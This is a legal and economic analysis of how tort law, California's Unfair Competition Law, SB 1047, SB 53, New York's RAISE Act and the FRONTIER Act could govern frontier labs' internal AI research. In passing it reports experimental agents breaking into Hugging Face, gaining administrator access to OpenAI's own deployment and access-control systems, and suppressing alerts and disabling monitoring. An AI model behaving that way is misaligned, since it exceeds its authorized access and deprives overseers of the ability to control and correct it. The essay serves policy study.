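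Private plaintiffs need standing before they can argue any of this, and the law treats them very differently from the attorney general. Anyone could once sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations, and in 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they were injured and lost money or property because of the practice. A person who fears extinction doesn't meet that requirement, because they haven't lost money or property.

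An advocacy group may still qualify to sue because of its own spending. In 2023 California's Supreme Court considered a suit by the California Medical Association against the insurer Aetna, which had allegedly penalized doctors for referring patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The court held that this could count as lost money, since the association paid its staff and could have assigned them other work. The group had to have spent the money responding to a threat to its mission, and money spent on the lawsuit did not count.

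This is the natural route for Public Citizen and its partners. If an organization that usually works on child safety or consumer rights had to move staff onto work about AI agents after July, it could claim the cost of their time. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because the defendants will say it would have spent the money on warning people about AI anyway. All four groups would also have to connect their spending to specific companies' practices. Time spent explaining the Hugging Face attack to members is fairly easy to connect to OpenAI but would be difficult to connect to Meta.

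Suing in state court was probably essential. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from doctors' groups that opposed an abortion drug, saying that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" in federal court. California's more generous rule lets a group sue over a risk that has injured nobody if the group has spent money responding to that risk. The rule does not make the risk itself a legal injury, but it could have a similar practical effect.

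Even with standing, the plaintiffs would have to show that developing frontier models is unlawful or unfair, and persuade a judge to halt work on which several of the world's largest companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. California judges sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle broad economic policy. In 2001 an appeals court refused on that ground to decide how a health insurer should share financial risk with the doctors and hospitals it worked with. A judge who found that question too complicated would probably not want to decide whether the world should have more capable AI. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing agents with hacking skills on any network connected to the internet, would be much easier to justify and enforce.

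An earlier lawsuit makes a less ambitious argument. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit whose lawyers also represent the four groups, sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack alone. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, take or use data and introduce a "computer contaminant". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

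The nonprofit's complaint involves an actual intrusion, but into someone else's computer. Only the computer's owner or lessee can sue under the computer crime law, so an outsider would need to sue under the Unfair Competition Law and show a loss of its own. The ban on blaming autonomous AI would clearly apply if Hugging Face sued, but it may not clearly apply to the nonprofit's case, because it covers cases where an AI system has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff".

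### When the agents broke into OpenAI itself

The California Attorney General alleges that swarms of experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to Hetzscholdt, these included systems for deploying models and controlling who has access to what. For anyone worried about losing control of AI, this may be more alarming than the Hugging Face break-in, because agents that control such systems could interfere with the people and tools that are supposed to supervise them.

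The incident has little significance in tort law. The victim was OpenAI, which will not sue itself, and nobody else has a claim under negligence law or the hacking statutes.

California's theories might still apply to a break-in that stayed inside the lab. A judge who compared the lab to a warehouse full of explosives could find a public nuisance before anything got out, though the state would find it much harder to prove interference with the public without an outside victim. The deception claim would need only a false statement about how OpenAI contained or monitored its agents. The nonprofits would need to have spent money responding to the incident, which they could hardly have done if OpenAI had kept it secret.

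The attorney general's main advantage over a private plaintiff is the power to demand a company's internal records before suing. A private plaintiff usually has to file a plausible lawsuit first, but the state could issue subpoenas during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed the figure of more than 80 incidents to Bonta's office during that investigation, and some of those incidents may have had no outside victim who could have sued.

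## What SB 1047 and later laws attach penalties to

A legislature can order labs to take precautions and let the attorney general sue for a civil penalty when a lab fails to take them, even if no one has been harmed. The penalty goes to the state. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, the country's first safety law for frontier AI. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of that law. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act.

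People often describe SB 1047 as a bill about the harm that models do after release. Its text supports that only in part.

### SB 1047's duties at each stage

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and some large modifications of such models.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the training run and every copy under the developer's control, and write and follow a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company's tests addressed the possibility of someone using the model to create another such model in a dangerous way, which is close to a description of automated AI research. The developer also had to take reasonable care to keep its models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

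The developer had more duties before using the model for anything except training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. If the risk of critical harm was still unreasonable, the developer could not use the model for anything beyond those three purposes.

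SB 1047 applied the same duties and the same ban to a lab's own use of a model as to its release.

The exception for training would probably not have covered most automated research, because it was limited to training or evaluating the same model. A lab that has one model write training code for its successor is not training or evaluating the first model. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, however, was an evaluation, so if it was reasonable, only the duties that began before training would have applied. The state could have argued that testing agents with hacking skills in an insecure sandbox is unreasonable.

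The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person
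- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The harm could result from a developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model, so the model did not have to be released. Developers also had to report any incident, such as a theft of weights or a critical failure of the lab's controls, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. They had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours, even if the incident had hurt nobody.

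### What the attorney general could have sued for

The attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked for a court order, damages and punitive damages. The main civil penalty was available only if the violation killed or injured someone, involved property damage or theft, or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". An injury could qualify even if it was far below the scale of a critical harm.

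SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those caps would be $100 million and $300 million. If the bill had been in force in July 2026, California could have sought a penalty of that size over the Hugging Face break-in, but it would have had to prove that poor security broke the law and either damaged property or posed an imminent threat. Hugging Face's own claim might have been worth about $2.3 million, even with large punitive damages.

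The bill would have done less about dangers that build up slowly. In the medicine example, a lab's agents changed a grading method in March 2027, and the change put a woman in the hospital 14 months later. In March the change had injured no one and posed no imminent threat, so the state could have asked a court to order better safeguards but could not have collected the main penalty.

The usual description of SB 1047 is therefore right about some of its provisions, but it leaves out the duties before training, the reports of incidents that hurt nobody, and the limits on internal use. The main penalty did require actual harm or an imminent threat, and the outright ban did not apply to training or evaluation. A developer also had to keep its safety protocol and test records for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years, which makes little sense for a model the lab never releases.

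SB 1047 would not have given injured people a new right to sue or changed their existing claims. It would have let a court collect from a lab's affiliated companies if the lab had unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability.

### SB 53 and internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

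Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights and reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the lab. About every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

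SB 53 is more explicit about internal use than SB 1047 was, but it mostly requires disclosure and does not forbid a lab to use a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

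SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident must involve actual harm to qualify. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 would not require a report if a foreign spy copied an unreleased model but had not yet hurt anyone with it. SB 1047 would have required one if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

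A lab must report an incident that harmed nobody only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which is closer to a reportable incident. But the lab is the first to judge whether such an episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

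The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer can be penalized even if no injury occurs, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework.

SB 53 partly closes a gap in consumer protection law, under which a lab can avoid a deception claim by promising nothing. A large lab now has to make promises about internal use, but they can be modest because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. If a lab promises that people will review every change its agents make and then stops the reviews, it can owe $1 million. It would probably owe nothing for taking the same risk if it had promised only to review changes "as appropriate."

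### New York's version

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

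The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law, and nearly the same list of reportable incidents. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Labs send the reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and that office can write further reporting rules. It could correct the main weakness of both laws without a new statute by requiring reports of escapes that injured nobody, although labs might argue in court that this went beyond its powers.

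The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A research agent that a lab built and used only in San Francisco would probably fall outside it.

As in California, the attorney general enforces these duties. A clause in the act specifies that it creates no private right of action (a right for individuals to sue over a violation). SB 53 has no such clause, but it does not give injured people a right to sue either. The only people it newly allows to sue are certain employees who work on safety risks, if their lab punishes them for reporting a serious danger or tries to stop them from reporting it.

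California's Unfair Competition Law often lets people sue over a violation of another statute even when that statute gives them no right to sue. Someone who lost money or property because a lab broke SB 53 might be able to use it. She could ask for a court order or the return of her money, but not for damages, so the law would be of little use to someone who had been injured.

### The penalties next to a training budget

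The largest of these penalties is New York's $3 million for a repeat violation. Labs rarely publish what a training run costs, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. The New York maximum is 0.3% of that, and California's is 0.1%.

The maximum penalties are even smaller relative to a company's total AI spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months and have revenue above $5 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company at that spending threshold spends about $380,000 an hour on average, so it would spend the equivalent of New York's maximum penalty in about eight hours and California's in less than three.

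In California, a lab that sent none of its four quarterly summaries in a year could owe $4 million. But even 50 violations at $1 million each would cost only half as much as a first violation of SB 1047 involving a $1 billion model. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that ignored a duty for a year could owe $365 million.

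### Using a broken statute in a negligence case

SB 53 and the RAISE Act may matter more in ordinary negligence suits than these penalties suggest. Both leave existing claims in place, and someone injured by a lab could use a violation of either law to show that the lab was careless.

Lawyers call this negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that a man who drove his buggy at night without the lights the law required was negligent for that reason alone. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

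The plaintiff also has to show that the violation caused her injury, and that the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like her. In the classic example of a claim that failed this test, the 1874 English case *Gorris v. Scott*, a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep off a ship that lacked the pens the law required. The pens would have saved the sheep, but he lost because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading among animals.

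Suppose an escaped research agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient is injured. If the lab had sent its quarterly summary to the state two weeks late, the delay would do little to help her tort claim. The summary exists to inform officials, and she could not show that sending it on time would have prevented the escape.

She would have a much better argument if the lab's framework said that staff would watch every agent with network access, and nobody was watching this one. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so breaking that promise would also violate the statute. The lab would reply that the law concerns disasters that hurt more than 50 people, not an injury to one patient. It could add that the California Legislature described the law's main purpose as transparency. She could answer that, in the same passage, the Legislature said safety will depend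 in part on developers "taking due care". No court has decided the question, and a judge could reasonably rule for either side.

Even without the presumption, she could show the jury the framework. Courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In 1968 California's Supreme Court allowed a police department's driving rules as evidence in a case about a collision with a police car heading to an emergency. But breaking an internal rule does not by itself prove carelessness. In a 2005 suit against the Metropolitan Opera, New York's highest court held that a company's rules do not count against it at all if they demand more than reasonable care. Otherwise companies would have a reason to set themselves low standards.

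SB 53 may give labs a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since an ambitious framework is easier to break and a breach can lead to both a penalty and a lawsuit. But mandatory publication also pushes labs to promise more, because it lets plaintiffs compare them. If four labs say that people review all changes to their training code and a fifth does not, someone injured by the fifth lab's model can argue that the lab fell below the industry's standard. SB 1047 would have written this comparison into law by listing the quality of a developer's protocol relative to its competitors' among the factors for deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

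A plaintiff would also want the lab's summaries of risk from internal use, which could show what the lab knew before the accident. Neither state will release them under its public records law, so she would probably have to demand them from the lab during her lawsuit.

### Bills that would limit liability

Legislatures can also remove tort claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain information about their models. The bill would do little to protect a lab whose research agent had escaped, because no professional or client would be involved. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends.

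A broader Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for very large disasters if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A lab that was merely careless would still have to pay for a small accident but not for a catastrophe. This would sharply reduce its expected liability for its most dangerous research, although it would still have reason to avoid recklessness. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, which Trahan's office groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

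The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would shield auditors rather than labs from liability. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how well they control catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury that the auditor caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

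There is a reasonable case for the shield, since few firms would accept the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But it would also prevent victims from holding a merely careless auditor liable. They could still sue the lab, since the shield does not cover developers.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed a statute doing so for AI. The Trump administration has tried other means. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase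 State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

In March 2026, the White House also recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. Depending on its wording, such a law could protect a lab from state penalties after a thief uses its stolen weights.

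The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft in June. The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

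For internal research, the federal rules would be stricter than the state laws they would replace. According to the summary by Trahan's office, a loss of control is a reportable incident even if it injures no one, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The secretary of commerce could also order a lab to suspend development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab that defied the order could owe up to $10 million a day, even if the model had never harmed anyone.

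Ordinary tort claims would mostly survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws, including negligence. A lab might still raise the bill as a defense. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from adding "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked negligence claims over those devices. A lab could similarly argue that a jury that faulted it for having no outside auditor would be imposing a new auditing obligation. The plaintiff would have the better argument, since the same duty of care applies to every other business.

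This bill will also lapse when the current session ends, and Democrats will control the next House. In November, Trahan proposed replacing the ban on state rules with a federal minimum, or "floor", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. It is not obvious whether SB 53 would qualify, because it covers fewer incidents than the FRONTIER Act and has lower penalties, but lets certain employees sue a lab that punishes them for reporting a danger.

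## How far the prospect of paying damages changes research decisions

The FRONTIER Act would leave ordinary negligence claims in place, and those claims could cost a lab far more than a $1 million penalty. People can bring them only after someone has been hurt. But a lab that expects to pay for injuries its model causes after release already has a reason to be careful during the research.

In the medicine example, a lab's agents proposed a new grading method in March. Suppose the method has a 10% chance of producing a model that lies about its checks, that such a model would do $40 million of harm after release, and that the victims would win half the time. The lab's expected liability is 0.1 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $2 million. Comparing the old and new methods in March for $500,000 would be well worth the money if it revealed the flaw.

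The lab might instead wait and test the finished model in November. If those tests catch 80% of such flaws, the remaining expected liability is only $400,000, which does not justify the comparison by itself. But if the tests do find the flaw, the lab has to retrain the model for $10 million. This adds an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $800,000, which makes the comparison in March worth its cost. Liability for released models can therefore make labs more careful much earlier, partly because flaws found late are expensive to fix.

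This effect weakens as the link between the research and the injury becomes less direct. If the flaw passed through several models before it hurt anyone, the victims' chance of winning might fall from one in two to one in twenty. The expected liability would then be $200,000, and the lab would save money by skipping the comparison. A final judgment can also take several years or even decades, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and the people who approved the grading method may have left by then. If the lab never releases the model or anything built from it, liability gives it a reason to prevent escapes and thefts but little else.

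A lawsuit can also harm a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that this harm deters companies more effectively than the money they lose in court. Concern for their reputation should make labs more careful than these calculations imply, at least about mistakes that would become public.

### Weil's case for liability as the main instrument

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that the core problem with frontier AI is that developers create risks that other people bear. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Governments can do this for climate change with a tax, because they can measure carbon dioxide and estimate the damage each ton does. Nobody can put a similar price on a decision about how to train a model. But when an AI system injures someone, it is often possible to trace the injury to a particular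 company, so Weil prefers liability to a tax. He adds that companies respond to the liability they expect rather than to the awards. He wants legislatures to clarify the rules before courts decide the first big cases.

The argument for liability is attractive for work inside labs, which regulators understand poorly. A regulator would have to decide which training methods were safe and revise its rules whenever the methods changed. A lab that expected to pay for accidents could instead use its own knowledge to choose precautions. Strict liability would also reward it for discovering a precaution that no regulator had thought of. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects liability to encourage companies to do more alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. He also expects it to encourage tests of new models before deployment, "potentially including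 broad internal deployment."

Weil also thinks that liability works well when experts disagree. Legislators who write safety rules have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, while a court can wait to see whether anyone is harmed. Under a liability system, the participants in the Georgetown workshop would not have to settle their dispute about automated research.

But the labs would still have to estimate the danger for themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a problem like the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Suppose several labs are considering whether to let agents change training code without review. The change would be worth $50 million to each lab and would cause $100 million of expected damage, but their estimates of the damage range from $20 million to $200 million. Only the labs that estimate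 less than $50 million will go ahead, and they are the ones that underestimate the damage most. To address this, Weil proposes mandatory insurance, which would bring in a more cautious company to judge the risk.

Weil concedes that strict rules in one country could push AI development into others, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country. He also expects liability to do little if governments take over the labs, because officials care more about politics than about damages. These problems are less pressing while the leading American labs are private companies with most of their assets at home. Theft is a more immediate problem. Weil accepts that labs may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, however much they expect to pay in damages, and that some security rules and direct government help may be necessary.

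### Shavell's comparison with regulation

The standard comparison of liability with regulation is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell. He argues that liability works worse than regulation when regulators know more about the risks than companies do, when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued for it, or when lawsuits cost more than inspections.

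Labs know far more about their research than any agency does, which favors liability over regulation. However, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that this is mainly an argument for strict liability. A court applying the negligence rule has to work out which precautions were worth taking, much as a regulator does.

Liability also tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm has occurred. If a research practice causes an accident once in a century, a regulator who inspects it every year will make a hundred inspections for each lawsuit.

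The other two considerations favor regulation. People injured by a chatbot usually know which company made it, but if the flaw began three models earlier, they may never learn where it came from. Shavell gives the example of people exposed to an invisible, odorless carcinogen, who may not know they were exposed, so the government is often better placed to act. And a lab that caused a catastrophe could not pay for all the damage.

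Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he argued that neither works well enough alone and that using both is generally better. Regulators set imperfect rules because they do not know enough about the risks, and companies give less weight to damages they may never have to pay.

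Harm from automated research could be enormous and hard to trace, so it seems closer to harm from a chemical plant than from an ordinary road accident. Ramakrishnan has moved toward this view. In a 2024 newspaper article he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, and he wanted the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks in advance.

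### When the damage exceeds the lab's assets

A company can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it does. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that this limit can leave a company with too little reason to be careful in a dangerous activity or to avoid the activity altogether.

Ramakrishnan applies this to an AI developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% if the developer does nothing, and it can reduce that risk by adopting one of three safety regimes. He does not calculate the total expected costs, but they follow from his figures. The developer's total is the cost of the regime plus the remaining risk multiplied by $5 billion, the most it can lose. Society's total is calculated the same way, but with the remaining risk multiplied by the full $200 billion.

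| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. That saves it $145 million compared with the comprehensive one but costs society as a whole about $1.6 billion.

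Negligence can do better, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer will comply, because compliance costs $50 million and the basic regime would cost $60 million including expected damages. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, compliance costs $200 million, so the developer will keep the basic regime for $60 million and accept losing any lawsuit. The comprehensive regime is the best one for society, so a court that set the right standard would improve the developer's precautions less than one that set a lower standard.

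Shavell shows that negligence still produces enough care when a company's assets are somewhat smaller than the harm, but not when they are much smaller. By Ramakrishnan's figures, a developer would need about $30 billion in assets before it obeyed a comprehensive standard under negligence, and about $37.5 billion before it chose the comprehensive regime under strict liability.

The largest developers have far more than that. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth more than a trillion dollars, so either rule might lead it to adopt the comprehensive regime. But victims could collect only what was left after the disaster, and a company's share price might collapse after it caused one. A catastrophe could also do much more than $200 billion of damage.

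The calculation for negligence assumes that the developer knows what a jury would accept. Ramakrishnan argues that it doesn't need to be certain, because even a modestly better chance of escaping liability would be a significant incentive when the stakes are so high. That is doubtful for a developer with only $5 billion. Its expected liability under the advanced regime would be at most 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, so raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points would be worth $2.5 million. If it were sure to lose with the basic regime, it would pay for the advanced one only if that gave it a better than 60% chance of winning. Few companies would be so confident about a jury's verdict after a $200 billion catastrophe. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for a company with $500 billion to lose, because the same ten points would be worth $250 million if the harm were at least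 $500 billion.

Some precautions make a disaster smaller without making it less likely, and strict liability does even less to encourage these. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion. Either would bankrupt the developer, so if the more dangerous release is also more profitable, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer one. The same applies to a lab deciding how many computers its research agents could reach if they escaped, once an escape would be bad enough to bankrupt the lab. Under negligence, a jury might at least give the lab credit for limiting the damage.

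Ramakrishnan also expects a negligence rule to give a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell executives that following the best safety practices offers some protection against ruin. They could not make that argument under strict liability. This is plausible for a decision to release a model, which lawyers are likely to review, but less so for the changes that agents make to training code, most of which lawyers are unlikely to see.

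Shavell mentions a more direct solution, taxing the expected harm in advance. In Ramakrishnan's example, the basic regime leaves $2 billion of expected harm, and a developer with $5 billion could pay a tax of that amount. With the tax, its totals would match society's and it would choose the comprehensive regime. But the government would have to know how much each decision added to the risk, a difficulty Weil raises about AI risk taxes in general.

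A regulator could instead order the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime. This also requires an estimate of the risk, but a much rougher one. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime costs an extra $150 million and removes $800 million of expected harm, so the order would be justified even if the regulator had overestimated the benefit fivefold. The penalty for disobeying would have to be far larger than those in SB 53, or a lab could safely ignore the order.

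### Why a lab might prefer not to know

A lab has to notice a danger before it can do much about it, and the prospect of lawsuits can discourage it from looking. Ramakrishnan's concern, mentioned earlier, is that investigating a risk creates evidence that the company knew about it. As a result, a lab that investigates a risk and makes its model safer can even end up paying more in damages.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new training method has a flaw that would cause $20 million of injuries. If the lab has no records of the problem, victims will win 30% of the time, so the lab's expected liability is 0.2 × 0.3 × $20 million, or $1.2 million. A $200,000 study would reveal the flaw, and a $1 million fix would halve the injuries. But the study would also be evidence that the lab knew about the remaining danger, so victims might win 80% of the time. The lab's expected cost would then be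 $200,000 + 0.2 × ($1 million + 0.8 × $10 million), or $2 million. The study and fix would prevent half of the expected injuries but leave the lab $800,000 worse off.

A jury might instead treat the study as a sign of care. In this example, the lab gains from the study as long as the victims' chance of winning stays below 40%. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could help by specifying that an investigation counts as evidence against negligence. That seems sensible if the evidence is not conclusive, because a lab that studied a danger thoroughly and then ignored it should not escape liability.

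The problem is worse when all the evidence is inside the company. Users, academics and journalists will examine a public chatbot even if its developer does not, so flaws the developer avoided looking for may still become public. Nobody outside the lab can test a research agent that never leaves it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because society relies so heavily on the labs to discover whether models might evade human control.

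Failing to test a dangerous system can itself be careless, although a victim then has to show what the test would have found. Employees also notice problems and write emails about them, and a plaintiff can demand those emails. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant records, but this duty does not require it to create new ones.

Labs also have their own reasons to look for misbehavior by their agents. OpenAI has published such findings without a court order. An agent that falsifies its results wastes the lab's time and computing power. This motive is strongest for failures that slow down research and weaker for those that might speed it up, such as an agent secretly using other people's computers.

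Van der Merwe and colleagues mention strict liability as another possible remedy, since a lab would have to pay whether or not it had known about the danger. Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors, has since become more skeptical and now argues that strict liability would be at most a partial remedy, because proof of what a lab knew could still lead to punitive damages. Strict liability would also weaken labs' incentive to keep logs, as discussed above.

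A legislature could require labs to look for risks. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) proposed a duty to test for emergent capabilities, meaning abilities a model develops unexpectedly. He also recommended stronger duties in advance where harm would be hard to undo, as with uncontrolled model behavior. SB 53 and the RAISE Act go a little way in this direction, but largely let labs decide how thoroughly to assess the risks of internal use.

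Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to punish a lab for not investigating its risks. If it injured someone, it could owe extra damages for failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or for failing to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the officers and directors of a lab that had hired no investigators could be personally liable. Personal liability is probably the most useful of these ideas for the largest risks, since extra damages have no effect on a company that is already bankrupt. He doubts that any of these measures would be enough, and wants independent outsiders to have the legal power to check, before anyone is hurt, how labs investigate their risks.

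### Gambling near insolvency

A lab that has already caused a lot of harm may also become more reckless. Suppose it has $5 billion and faces a $20 billion lawsuit that it thinks it has an 80% chance of losing. If it just waits for the verdict, its owners have a 20% chance of keeping the $5 billion, which is worth $1 billion on average.

Suppose the lab can risk all its money on a faster research program, which has a 10% chance of earning $40 billion and will otherwise leave it with nothing. A healthy lab would refuse, because the program would turn $5 billion into an average of $4.5 billion. But if the program succeeds, the lab in trouble will have $45 billion, enough to pay its victims and keep $25 billion. The expected value for its owners is 0.1 × (0.8 × $25 billion + 0.2 × $45 billion), or $2.9 billion, nearly three times what they could expect by waiting. If the program fails, the lab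 will have no money left to pay anyone else it has injured, so most of the danger to other people does not affect its decision.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan considers it especially dangerous in AI, where companies are already racing to build systems far more capable than humans. A lab running out of money for ordinary commercial reasons, with no lawsuit pending, would face a similar temptation.

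A lab might have less need to take the gamble if it expected the government to rescue it. Ramakrishnan answers that the officers and directors making the decision could generally still expect to lose money, status and power if the company became insolvent.

He thinks the negligence rule might reduce the temptation. The lab is less likely to lose under negligence than under strict liability, and reckless behavior before the trial could turn the jury against it. The risk of angering the jury is more relevant to a product launch than to internal research, because jurors cannot punish conduct they never hear about. The victims' lawyers could ask for records of the new program, but a judge might decide that the records had too little to do with the original accident.

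A shortage of money would probably restrain the lab more than the jury would. Training a frontier model is expensive, and investors will hesitate to fund a company that may owe its next $20 billion to accident victims. But automated research weakens this restraint. A lab that already has capable agents, and has paid for the computing power to run them, can speed up its research by having people review less of the agents' work. It needs no new investors to do this, and people outside the lab might not notice.

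## Making labs pay for near misses

A lab cannot pay full damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, and nobody would be left to sue over human extinction. Weil wants courts to charge for such risks earlier, when one of the lab's systems has caused a smaller accident and the lab can still pay. The lab would pay compensatory damages to the people it had injured. If the accident showed that something far worse could easily have happened, the lab would also pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

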